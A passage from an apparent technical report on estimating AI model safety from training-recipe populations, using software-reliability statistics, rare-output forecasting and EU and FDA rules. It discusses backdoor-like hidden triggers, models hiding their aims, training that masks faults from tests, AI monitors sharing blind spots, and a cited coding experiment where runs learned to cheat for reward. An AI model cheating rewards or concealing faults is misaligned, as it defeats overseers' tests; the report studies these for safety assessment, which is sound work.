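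Copies of the same program can behave differently if their circumstances differ slightly. Some fault-tolerant computers made by Tandem ran two loosely synchronised copies of the same software, which protected them from 82% of failures caused by software. Two copies of a language model that sample their answers at random may likewise respond differently to the same prompt. But they have the same probability of giving a harmful response, so studying a second copy cannot show how much models from the same training recipe vary.

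The relevant population consists of the programs that developers might have written for the same task. Its counterpart in machine learning is the training ensemble.

### Programs that might have been written

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee proposed a model of this population. A "demand" is an occasion on which a program has to act, such as a dangerous rise in a reactor's temperature. In the model, both the demand that occurs and the program the developers write are random. The difficulty of a demand x, written θ(x), is the probability that a randomly developed program fails on it. Jordan in effect estimated an image's difficulty by calculating the share of networks that misclassified it.

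The average of θ over all demands is the probability of failure on demand for a randomly developed program. The corresponding quantity for an AI training recipe is the algorithm risk R(A), with a loss of 1 for each failure.

Eckhardt and Lee wanted to know how much safety a second program adds. Suppose two teams, working separately, each write a program that can shut down a reactor. The system fails only if both programs fail. On any given demand x, their failures are independent, so the chance that both fail is θ(x)². Averaging over demands gives

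P(both fail) = E[θ(X)²] = E[θ(X)]² + Var(θ(X))

The first term is the result of assuming that failures are independent across all demands. The second is zero only if every demand is equally difficult. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the demand is hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

Littlewood and colleagues illustrate the model with five possible demands and four possible programs. Each entry in the last column of the table is the sum of the probabilities of the demands on which that program fails.

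| Program | Chance that developers write it | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | x₅ | Probability of failure on demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | | fails | | fails | | 0.0055 |
| 2 | 20% | | | fails | fails | | 0.0085 |
| 3 | 40% | | | fails | fails | | 0.0085 |
| 4 | 30% | | | | | fails | 0.0005 |
| Difficulty θ(x) | | 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.0058 on average |
| Probability of this demand | | 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.004 | 0.0045 | 0.0005 | |

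A randomly developed program fails with probability 0.0058. Two of them both fail with probability

0.001 × 0.1² + 0.004 × 0.6² + 0.0045 × 0.7² + 0.0005 × 0.3² = 0.0037

If the two programs failed independently, the probability that both fail would be 0.0058², or 0.0000336, about 110 times lower. When one program fails, the other also fails 64% of the time.

None of the four programs has the average failure probability. If the safety requirement is a failure probability of at most 0.006, the average meets it, but developers have a 60% chance of writing program 2 or program 3, neither of which meets it.

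The figure of 0.0037 for two programs is just as unrepresentative. In 42% of cases, exactly one of the teams writes program 4, and the two programs never fail together. In another 36%, each team writes program 2 or 3, and the pair fails with probability 0.0085, so the second program does not improve reliability.

Littlewood and colleagues write that the model does not help estimate the reliability of a particular system. Measuring θ(x) would require many separately developed programs for the same task, and real projects produce one or two. They also show that averages can mislead someone choosing between methods. In a hypothetical case, adding a second program only halves the average failure probability, from 0.001 to 0.0005. But the upper bound on failure probability that developers could promise with 99% confidence falls tenfold, from 0.01 to 0.001, because the second program protects mainly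 against an unusually bad first one.

A later model by Littlewood and Miller allows the two programs to come from different methods, A and B. The variance in the formula then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A(X)] E[θ_B(X)] + Cov(θ_A(X), θ_B(X))

If the demands that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the pair does better than independence would imply. A developer who uses one AI model to monitor another would want the two models to differ in this way. In the refusal experiment by Chang and colleagues, however, even models trained on different text collections tended to fail on the same prompts. Those models were all the same size and had the same kind of safety training, so models that differ more might share fewer failures.

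### Separate programs for one task

Engineers have tried to exploit such differences through N-version programming, in which several teams write programs from the same specification and the system takes a majority vote of their outputs. Knight and Leveson tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had twenty-seven students at two universities each write a program to decide, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They told the students not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a reference program they had good reason to trust.

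Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the same specification to AI coding agents. They combined five agent systems, 23 language models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Programs tested | 27 | 48 |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 27 |
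| Average failures per program in a million tests | 702 | 387 |
| Median failures | 97 | 0 |
| Failures by the worst program | 9,656 | 10,469 |
| Tests on which at least two programs failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |

The expected figure for 1986 comes from Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Both experiments clearly contradict independent failure, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts.

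In each experiment, a single program caused over half of the failures. The average failure rate therefore describes a typical program poorly and dangerously understates how often the worst one fails. The 200 initial tests were too few to exclude such programs reliably. A program that fails on 1% of inputs, like the worst program of 2026, has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random tests.

People and AI agents both made geometry mistakes. Several students had to decide whether three points lay on a straight line, which they could do by measuring the angle at one of the points. The points are in line if that angle is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot to check for one of those two values. As a result, one student's program failed 231 tests. Another's failed only 37, all of which the first program also failed.

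To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given radius, many of the agents used the circle that passes through all three. For a long, thin triangle, that circle is much larger than the smallest one that contains the points. Changing the programming language did little to prevent such shared errors. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs.

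Across every possible group of three programs in Knight and Leveson's data, voting still made the groups about ten times more reliable, on average, than single programs. But some groups were considerably less reliable than some single programs. Littlewood and colleagues warn that even if the average improvement carried over to realistic problems, it would not justify strong claims about any particular group. They add that people want trustworthy claims about a particular system in safety-critical work.

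The groups of three in the 2026 experiment averaged 131 failures, compared with 387 for single programs. About 68% of the groups never failed, and the rest averaged roughly 416 failures, about three times the average for all groups. A developer who picked three programs at random would therefore be likely to get a group that never failed, but would have almost a one-in-three chance of getting one much worse than average. Voting did limit the damage, since no group failed more than 419 times.

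Both experiments used one small program, and Knight and Leveson caution that their result may not extend to other programs. Ron and colleagues also ran each combination of agent, model and language only once, so their experiment can't separate differences between combinations from random variation between runs of the same combination.

### What a good process can prove

A company that cannot demonstrate a program's reliability directly may point to its development process instead. Littlewood and Strigini restate this as a statistical argument. The new program belongs to a population, such as everything the company has made with the same methods, and the earlier members were reliable, so the new one probably is too. The argument can fail if the company has seen too few members of that population, or if the new program differs from them in some important way.

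To find out how much a good record is worth, suppose that each project succeeds independently with the same unknown probability p, and that every value of p is equally likely at the start. The chance of n successes in a row is then the average of pⁿ over all values from 0 to 1, which is 1/(n + 1). The chance of n + 1 successes in a row is 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second by the first gives the probability that the next project succeeds:

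P(next project succeeds, given n successes in n projects) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

After twenty successes and no failures, the chance of success is 21/22, or about 95.5%. A 4.5% chance of failure is far too high for a system that could kill hundreds of people. To reduce it to one in 1,000, the company would need 998 successes in a row.

Someone with more faith in the process could start from a more favourable assumption, equivalent to 998 imaginary successes, which gives the first project a 99.9% probability of success. After twenty real successes, the probability for the next project rises only to 99.902%. Nearly all the confidence was there before the first project, so the company would have to justify it in some other way.

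Littlewood and Strigini think the assumptions behind the formula are probably too generous. "Success" here means that the program actually meets its reliability requirements. Establishing that for a flight-control system might take decades of operation, so twenty projects without a known disaster may not all be successes.

They also point out that nobody has a convincing measure of how similar two software projects are. They ask how similar building a system that lands an aircraft automatically is to building one that controls it throughout the flight. A developer who cites the safety of earlier AI models has the same difficulty showing how similar those models are to the new one.

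Engineers in other fields reduce this problem by changing a trusted design only a little at a time. That works less well for software, because even a small repair can introduce a much worse fault. Littlewood and colleagues describe a conservative policy of treating a repaired program as new and counting only its operation since the repair. Under this policy, a developer who fine-tuned a language model could not count any experience with the earlier weights.

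### The case for standards based on process

Regulators nevertheless rely heavily on process when they certify software. For civil aircraft, the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of operation. This is not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. But a billion hours is more than 100,000 years, and Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software requires.

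Because of this difficulty, DO-178, the guidance for avionics software, sets no numerical limit on software errors and instead describes good development practice. Littlewood and Strigini interpret this as an admission that regulators need a very low failure probability, cannot get proof of it, and will accept "some other, insufficient method of certification".

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, also recommends development practices, which become stricter as the software becomes more critical. This approach has considerable merit. People introduce design faults while specifying and writing a program, and careful work at that stage can prevent faults too rare for any test to find. An auditor can check whether a team followed the practices. Littlewood and colleagues also accept that, before a program exists, the best available guide to choosing a method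 is evidence about how well different methods work on average. Refusing to certify software at all would carry risks too, since flight-control computers can protect an aircraft against some pilot errors.

These are good reasons to require a careful process, but they don't establish how reliable the resulting program is. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the question in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), about twenty years after their original analysis. They call the approach of standards like IEC 61508 reasonable in principle, but find little hard evidence that the recommended practices improve the chances of success. For example, nobody systematically records how often a property that engineers have "proved" about a program turns out to be false. Littlewood and Strigini also find it astonishing that people who depend on IEC 61508 still can't agree on what compliance implies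 about a system's dependability.

Some readers used Littlewood and Strigini's earlier paper to defend DO-178. These readers argued that since nobody can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion hours, regulators were right to certify aircraft without such a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another still has to argue that the preferred set makes accidents less frequent, which is a claim about probabilities. They also suggest that good practice is better evidence that a program has no faults than that its failure rate is below a particular number.

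Their earlier paper describes a more cautious policy from the British nuclear industry. The industry's guidelines did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software had a probability of failure on demand below one in 10,000, however good the development process. If a plant needed more protection than that, its designers had to provide a separate safety mechanism. An AI regulator could similarly limit how much safety a developer may claim based on a training recipe, and require other safeguards when more safety is needed. The developer could not simply multiply the failure probabilities of the model and the safeguard, because both may fail on the same difficult inputs, for example if the safeguard is another model trained on similar data.

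## Combining a population estimate with tests of the model itself

Most developers will have some evidence about the training recipe and some about the deployed model. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, combines the two. The prior probability that the deployed model is unsafe is the fraction of the recipe's runs that yield an unsafe model. The result of testing the deployed model then raises or lowers that probability.

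### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 1% of a recipe's runs yield an unsafe model, and that a test passes every safe model and catches 90% of unsafe ones. Out of 100,000 runs, 1,000 would be unsafe, and 100 of those would get through the test along with all 99,000 safe models. A model that passes therefore has a 100 in 99,100 chance of being unsafe, or about 0.1%. In general, if p is the prior and c is the share of unsafe models that the test catches,

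P(unsafe, given a pass) = p(1 − c) / (1 − pc)

| Share of unsafe models the test catches | If 0.1% of runs are unsafe | If 1% are | If 10% are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 20% | 0.08% | 0.8% | 8.2% |
| None | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

A developer can make up for a worse recipe with a better test when the test catches most unsafe models. If the test catches few of them, the combined estimate stays close to the prior, and a useless test doesn't change the prior at all.

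The auditors of Alder, the imaginary model with four reference classes, had no statistics on runs of its recipe that also passed the tests. Bayes' rule can give the share of those runs that are unsafe. If 10% of the recipe's runs are unsafe, and the tests catch 90% of unsafe models and pass every safe one, then 1.1% of the runs that pass are unsafe. The auditors would still have to find out what share of unsafe models the tests catch. They could train some models to be unsafe and test those, but the result would apply to Alder only if models that become unsafe by accident are about as easy to catch.

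The prior may also be unreliable. Under the formula for a run of successes from the previous section, a developer who has trained ten models, all of them safe, should give the next one a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. A pass on the 90% test would reduce that to 0.9%. A developer with no earlier runs would start at 50%, which a pass would reduce to 9%. Few people would defend 50% as a serious estimate for a frontier model, but a developer who trains only once can't get a better one from retraining.

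A second test helps only if it catches unsafe models that the first one misses. If 1% of runs produce an unsafe model, two tests that each catch 90% of unsafe models leave a risk of 0.01% if their misses are unrelated, and 0.1% if they miss the same models. If 0.9% of runs have faults that tests can reveal, and another 0.1% have a fault that appears only when a user types a phrase no tester will think of, even unlimited testing leaves a risk of about 0.1%.

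To justify a lower figure, the developer would have to show that such hidden faults are rarer than that among the recipe's runs. The developer can't show this by retraining if no test detects the faults. The prior therefore matters most for faults that tests can't detect, whose frequency is also the hardest to measure.

### A long run without failures

So far a model has been either safe or unsafe. A model can also fail at any rate between never and always, and the usual evidence is that it has worked for some time without failing. Littlewood and Strigini calculate what such a record is worth to someone who begins with no idea how reliable a program is. If it has run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it will survive a further time t is

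t₀ / (t + t₀)

One way to get this result is to treat all failure rates as equally likely at the start. A program with a constant failure rate λ survives to time t₀ with probability e^(−λt₀). Integrating this over all values of λ gives 1/t₀, and the same integral for survival to t₀ + t gives 1/(t₀ + t). Dividing the second by the first gives the formula, t₀/(t₀ + t).

After t hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another t hours without one. The same formula works approximately for a language model if t is the number of requests instead of hours. After a million test requests without a failure, the model has a 50% chance of getting through the next million without one, and a 0.1% chance of getting through the next billion.

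A more confident assessor can credit the program with b hours of imaginary failure-free operation, which changes the formula to (b + t₀)/(b + t₀ + t). Littlewood and Strigini consider an assessor who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure but can test for only 1,000. That assessor would need b to be 999,000 hours. Almost all the confidence would come from the prior, so the prior would need a scientific basis.

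A developer's good record with earlier products usually covers too few products to give a strong prior for a new one, and even a long failure-free test is too short to make up the difference. Littlewood and Strigini agree that the record and the test together justify more confidence than either alone, but not "a dramatic improvement".

All these calculations assume that tests are independent, so that each gives the program a fresh chance to fail. Failures often cluster instead. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, use a model with two numbers. One is the probability of failure on demand, x, and the other is the probability λ that a failure on one test is followed by a failure on the next. The chance of passing n tests in a row is

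(1 − x)(1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))^(n − 1)

If x is one in 1,000, the chance of passing 3,000 tests is 5% when the tests are independent and 74% when λ is 90%. If λ is 100%, every test has the same outcome as the first, so 3,000 passes provide no more evidence than one.

This could easily happen with a language model if evaluators produce thousands of prompts by rewording a few dozen. Salako and Zhao conclude that assuming independence can make reliability assessments "extremely optimistic". They propose that assessors state how confident they are in independence, then work out the least favourable conclusion consistent with that statement.

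### The least favourable prior

That proposal is an example of conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference requires a complete prior, with a probability for every possible range of failure rates, but assessors rarely have evidence for that much detail. In the conservative version, the assessor states only the few probabilities they can defend. Infinitely many priors are consistent with those probabilities, and the assessor reports the worst result among them.

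Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, consider an assessor who wants to be about 99% sure that a program will handle its next 46 demands correctly. If the assessor treats all values of the probability of failure on demand as equally likely, the program must first handle 4,602 demands without failure.

Now suppose the assessor keeps only three facts from that prior: the failure probability has a 0.0001% chance of being at most one in a million, a 0.0099% chance of being between one in a million and one in 10,000, and a 99.99% chance of being higher. In the worst case consistent with these facts, the program must handle 46,861 demands, about ten times as many.

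By Salako and Muhammad's formula, the worst prior puts the whole 99.99% at a single failure probability of about 2.4 in 10,000. This value is the worst because a higher one would make the program less likely to have passed so many tests, while a lower one would make it less likely to fail in the next 46 demands. The assessor doesn't have to believe this strange prior, which is just the least favourable one that their three statements allow.

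If an assessor's statements do not limit how bad the program might be, a single failure can reduce the worst-case probability of future success to zero, however many demands the program has handled correctly. This can seem too harsh, but Salako and Muhammad call that objection misguided because the result accurately reflects how little the assessor could rule out. Their position is reasonable for a system that could kill people. However, it means that developers gain little from conservative inference unless they can defend a fairly strong statement before testing begins.

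### Probability of perfection

A good development process may support the claim that the program has no faults at all. In their 2011 review, Littlewood and Strigini call such a process evidence for a "probability of perfection", because recommended practices aim to avoid bugs, remove them or prove that there are none.

Salako and Muhammad describe how to use this probability. Let q be the probability that the program never fails, and suppose that the assessor knows nothing about how often it fails otherwise. After k demands without failure, the chance that it will handle the next m is at least the smallest value, over all failure probabilities x, of

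(q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^(k + m)) / (q + (1 − q)(1 − x)^k)

For an AI model, q could be the fraction of a recipe's runs that produce a model that never does some specified harmful thing. The table compares a q of 99% with the prior that treats all failure rates as equally likely, after a model has passed a million tests.

| Assumption before the tests | Chance of no failure in the next million requests | Chance of no failure in the next billion |
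|---|---|---|
| All failure rates equally likely | 50% | 0.1% |
| 99% chance of perfection, nothing known otherwise | At least 99.7% | At least 99.0% |

Perfection matters so much because a perfect model is no more likely to fail in a billion requests than in one. The tests add something to the estimate for the next million requests, since a model bad enough to fail soon would probably have failed already, but almost nothing to the estimate for the next billion, which stays close to the prior. A single failure would rule out perfection and leave the developer with no guarantee.

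The idea fits language models imperfectly. A model that samples its output usually gives at least a tiny probability to every possible text, including harmful ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) found that models which refuse a dangerous request on most attempts will sometimes answer it if someone keeps asking. "Perfect" would therefore have to mean that the model fails less often than some threshold, below which failures are too rare to matter. Evidence about process is poor support for a number like that. The idea makes more sense for a fault that a model either has or lacks, such as a hidden rule that makes it misbehave when a certain phrase appears in its input.

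### Selection among runs

How a developer chooses among several trained models can change the calculation. The simplest policy, discarding any model that fails the safety test and training another, leaves the figures in the first table unchanged. If 1% of runs are unsafe and the test catches 90% of unsafe models, a model that passes has a 0.1% chance of being unsafe, however many models the developer discarded before it.

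The frequentist bounds earlier in the report did need a correction when a developer tested several candidates, because they have to hold for every recipe, including one that produces only unsafe models. A developer who kept retraining with that recipe would eventually get a pass. The 1% prior here rules out such a recipe, but discarded models are also evidence about whether the prior is correct. With these figures, fewer than one run in 100 should fail the test, so a developer who has to discard three models in a row should stop believing that only 1% of models are unsafe.

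Adjusting the recipe until its models pass is riskier. Suppose that 100,000 runs of the original recipe would yield 1,000 unsafe models, of which the test catches 900. The developer changes the recipe so that none of its models fail. The change removes the fault in 450 of the 900 cases, but in the other 450 it only stops the test from detecting it. The new recipe yields 550 unsafe models, and all of them pass. The unsafe fraction has fallen from 1% to 0.55%, but a model that passes is now more than five times as likely to be unsafe as one that passed before the change.

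Only experiments can show how often adjustments hide faults instead of removing them. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, warn that a model trained against a risk score may lower its score without becoming safer. They fine-tuned language models to protect a secret password, using a score that measured only how likely the first word-piece of a reply was to be the password. A model could therefore have improved its score by revealing the password later in the reply. To check for this, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their 4-billion-parameter models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them only after the first word-piece, while the fine-tuned model never leaked it. As far as this check could detect, training had removed the fault, but showing this required a test that was not used in training.

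Software engineers face a related choice when a program fails during its acceptance tests and someone repairs it. They can restart the count of demands from zero, or they can keep the failure on the record and assume that the repair achieved nothing. Salako and Muhammad cite an analysis showing that keeping the failure on the record is more cautious. In their example with all failure probabilities equally likely, a program with one failure then needs 9,229 demands in total. Restarting after that failure would take at most 9,204, because the failure can come no later than the last of the original 4,602 demands and the program then needs another 4,602 to pass.

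Repeated repair also gives diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini report data from testing a command and control system. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the expected time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so later repairs remove rarer faults and improve reliability less.

Developers may also choose the most capable of several models. If capability is unrelated to safety, this doesn't change the chance that the chosen model is unsafe. Choosing the image classifier with the highest test score in Jordan's experiment would have been harmless in this way, because the scores were mostly luck. But if 1% of runs are unsafe and unsafe models always score higher than safe ones, the highest-scoring of ten models is unsafe whenever at least one of the ten is, which has a probability of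 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. Passing the 90% test would reduce this to about 1%, ten times the figure for a model chosen at random.

More capable models could also be less hazardous, in which case choosing the best model would make an unsafe one less likely. The coding experiment by Jose and Stastny is a reason to worry that more capable models are instead more hazardous. Only the runs that learned to cheat could earn high rewards, and only those runs became more misaligned, so picking the run with the highest reward would have meant picking a misaligned model.

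### Forecasting failures from near misses

Recording only whether a model fails a test discards much of the information the test could provide. If a model refuses a dangerous request, it matters whether its chance of complying was one in a billion or one in ten. Jones and colleagues use these probabilities to forecast failures too rare to appear during testing.

For each prompt, they measure the probability p that the model produces a given harmful output, then convert it to a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. They rank the prompts by score. A result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare extremes, suggests that near the top of the ranking

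log(share of prompts that score above s) ≈ as + b

This is a straight line, so they fit it to the ten highest scores and extend it.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, the top 1% each have at least a 5 in a million chance of producing harmful output, and the top 0.1% have at least a 6 in 10,000 chance. These probabilities correspond to scores of −2.5 and −2, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds half a point to the worst prompt's score. The worst of 10,000 prompts should score about −1.5, a 1.1% chance of harm, and the worst of 100,000 should score about −1, a 6.6% chance. The developer can therefore predict harmful output after release even if the model produced none in the test.

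Jones and colleagues tried this with requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of cases. Their forecasts for the single worst prompt were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores. A safety case could use forecasts this accurate as a warning, but a tenfold error is large if the model's risk is close to the limit.

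The method assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and that the test is large enough to show how extreme values are distributed. Schwarzer and Niekum show how the second assumption fails. In their password experiment, 0.32% of prompts were computer-optimised attacks. A test of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one, so the forecasts were too low. The method also underestimated the worst case for all eleven models when they tried it on toxic prompts from real conversations.

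To fix this, they fine-tuned the model so that its highest scores fell closer to the line, allowing only changes that would directly lower a score. This reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, and by a factor of 14 in a second experiment, where a small network had to cross a grid without stepping into traps. Without the restriction, training could make failures easier to predict by making them more common. In one such run, the forecasts improved while the highest probability of leaking the password rose from 0.11 to over 0.5.

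Forecasts of this kind need near misses. If a model misbehaves only when the prompt contains a secret phrase, it may score the same as a safe model on ordinary prompts and so receive the same forecast. A developer worried about such a fault would again have only the prior to rely on, unless someone could find evidence of the fault inside the network.

### Estimating risk from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, which works mainly on the theory of AI safety, proposes to look for that evidence in *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*. The paper argues that testers who search for dangerous inputs will sometimes find none even though some exist. A model that hides its aims might misjudge only one situation in a trillion. Searching would not find that situation, but a method that estimated the probability would still distinguish the model from a harmless one. The estimate could be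 rough, because a harmless model would be extremely unlikely to cause a complicated catastrophe by accident.

To illustrate, the centre imagines that an action is catastrophic only if 20 internal features of the network are all active at once. If each is active on one input in 100, and they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. An analyst could calculate this without seeing a catastrophic input, but would need to know which features matter and whether they are independent. They might not be, because a hidden rule might work by activating them together. The proposal also relies on a program that recognises catastrophic actions, which the centre does not yet know how to build.

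Wu and Hilton (2024) tested early versions of the idea in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, using language models with one, two or four layers. They picked words that each model would produce on between one in a billion and one in 100,000 random inputs. They measured the true frequencies by running each model on about 4 billion inputs, then gave each estimation method only enough computing power to run about 65,000.

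Importance sampling did best. In this method, the analyst draws inputs from a new distribution q that produces the rare output more often than the original distribution p, and corrects for the change by giving each input a weight:

P(rare output) = E_q[(p(x)/q(x)) × 1 if x produces the output, 0 if not]

For example, if the output appears on one input in ten under q, and those inputs are 100 million times rarer under p, the true probability is 0.1 × 10⁻⁸, or one in a billion. But importance sampling works only if the analyst finds some inputs that produce the output, so it would probably miss a well-hidden trigger.

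Wu and Hilton's alternative, which does not require such inputs, splits the network's internal activity on each input into two parts, then combines the first part from one input with the second part from another. This turns 65,000 real examples into over 4 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare output. The method beat ordinary sampling but not importance sampling. It treats the two parts as independent, which they may not be.

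*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) describes a newer method that reaches the rare output in stages. If one case in ten gets through each of eight stages, the overall probability is 10⁻⁸. When Parulekar and Liu penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the staged method beat the recombination method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the other. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, recombination could score better because it tends to overestimate. There is good reason to prefer overestimates in a safety case, but a method that tends to overestimate can still give an estimate that is too low.

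The centre has since produced a method that uses no sampled inputs. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start from a mathematical description of the inputs and calculate, layer by layer, how a particular network's weights transform it. They applied this to simple networks with random weights and 256 neurons per layer. Using about as much computation as running a network on 5,700 inputs, they estimated probabilities near two in a million with a typical error below 30%. Sampling 5,700 inputs would almost always have found no cases of events that rare.

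Wu and colleagues emphasise that they study fixed weights and random inputs, whereas most theory of wide networks studies fixed inputs and random weights. Their estimates are therefore individual-model claims. Their guarantee of accuracy, however, is a population-level claim, because it limits the squared error averaged over all the random networks someone might draw:

E_θ[(estimate for network θ − true value for network θ)²] = O(ε²)

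Here θ stands for the weights and ε is the target error. The estimate for a particular network could be much worse than average. The guarantee also does not cover trained networks, whose weights are far from random. Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will probably require a record of how training changed the weights, so even a method that starts from the finished model may need evidence about its training run.

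## Population claims in safety cases and regulation

Some regulators accept evidence about one model in place of tests of another, and some approve methods of retraining before the retrained models exist. Developers make similar inferences in their safety reports. In each case, someone has to decide how alike the models must be and which tests the new model must still pass.

### Similar to an assessed model

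The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following the European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Before releasing a model, a signatory must identify its large-scale risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control, and decide whether they are acceptable. It then sends the results to the AI Office, the EU body that oversees these duties.

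A developer can skip part of this work if a model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. An appendix to the Code, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, defines both terms. A reference model must normally have gone through the full assessment with acceptable results. Models that were on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 can also be reference models, even if nobody has assessed them under the Code. Either way, the developer must know the reference model in detail and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable.

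The new model then has to meet three conditions for the risk in question:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the risk to arise.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk, apart from negligible or harmless increases.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk, and has no other reason to expect an increase.

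If the model qualifies, its developer doesn't have to bring in outside evaluators before release or give them free access afterwards. The developer can also keep the summary of its safety report private. It must still run the benchmarks and give the AI Office a justification for the comparison.

The reference class here has two members, and evaluators may have examined only one of them closely. A speaker in the talk *The EU Code of Practice* illustrates the rule with Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models. A company that trains all three at once could show that Opus, the most capable, is safe and apply similar safeguards to the other two.

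This inference is strong for some risks. If experts cannot get Opus to give useful help with a biological weapon, a model that scores lower on every relevant test probably cannot give it either. The inference is much weaker for loss of control, which depends on what a model tends to do as well as what it can do. The required benchmarks measure only capabilities. The third condition covers tendencies, but it counts only known differences, and a developer who has not looked for a difference will not know of one. The Code requires developers to add a safety margin for uncertainty but does not specify its size.

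The conditions also do not distinguish a fine-tuned copy of the reference model from a model trained separately. In the refusal experiment by Chang and colleagues, sharing a pretraining run made models much more alike. A regulator could reasonably ask for more evidence when a model does not share the reference model's pretraining run.

The Code does seem to prevent developers from compounding small permitted increases in score by using each approved model as the reference for the next. A model released after the Code can serve as a reference only if it has completed the full assessment, so a model that skipped part of it should not qualify. Without this rule, if each new model were allowed to score 2% higher than its reference, the tenth could score 22% higher than the original.

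If a reference model loses its status, perhaps because someone discovers a serious fault, the developer has six months to find another reference or complete the steps it skipped. The developer must still keep risks acceptable during that time, but six months is a long time to leave those steps undone when the main reason for skipping them has gone.

### Approving a method of retraining

A device that uses AI to read medical scans may need retraining as patients and scanners change. In the United States, manufacturers generally have to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a significant change. A 2022 law, described in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, lets them instead submit a "predetermined change control plan" with the original application. If the FDA approves the plan, they can make the changes it describes without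 applying again.

Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a plan should list a few specific changes, describe how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. Changes must stay within the device's intended use. The manufacturer also sets the acceptance criteria in advance and commits not to release a change that fails them. Breaking an approved plan can make the device illegal to sell.

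The population is all the models that the approved method could produce and that would pass its tests. The FDA approves the plan before seeing any of them. Its evidence that they will resemble the original device comes from the limits on what may change and from rules about data, such as keeping test patients separate from training patients. Each new model must still pass its own tests, so the manufacturer never relies on the method alone.

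*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes one such update to Fibresolve, a program that helps doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring disease of the lungs, from chest scans. The first version used only the scans. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. Under the plan, the new version had to meet the original accuracy targets, and the researchers had to show that any drop in performance from the old version was less than ten percentage points.

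They ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease correctly identified | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Patients without it correctly identified | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The two versions gave the same answer for 290 of the 300 patients. This is good evidence that the second version is about as accurate as the first on patients like these, but not that either is good enough for every kind of patient. Both versions found only 11.8% of cases among people whose lung capacity was still well preserved, so a new model can match an earlier one and still share its weaknesses.

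A margin of ten points could also permit a gradual decline. With this many patients, an update that lost four points would probably pass, and five such updates would lose 20 points. To guard against this, the FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original device as well as with the previous version. Fixed targets also help, such as the requirement that Fibresolve identify more than 30% of patients with the disease and more than 80% of those without it.

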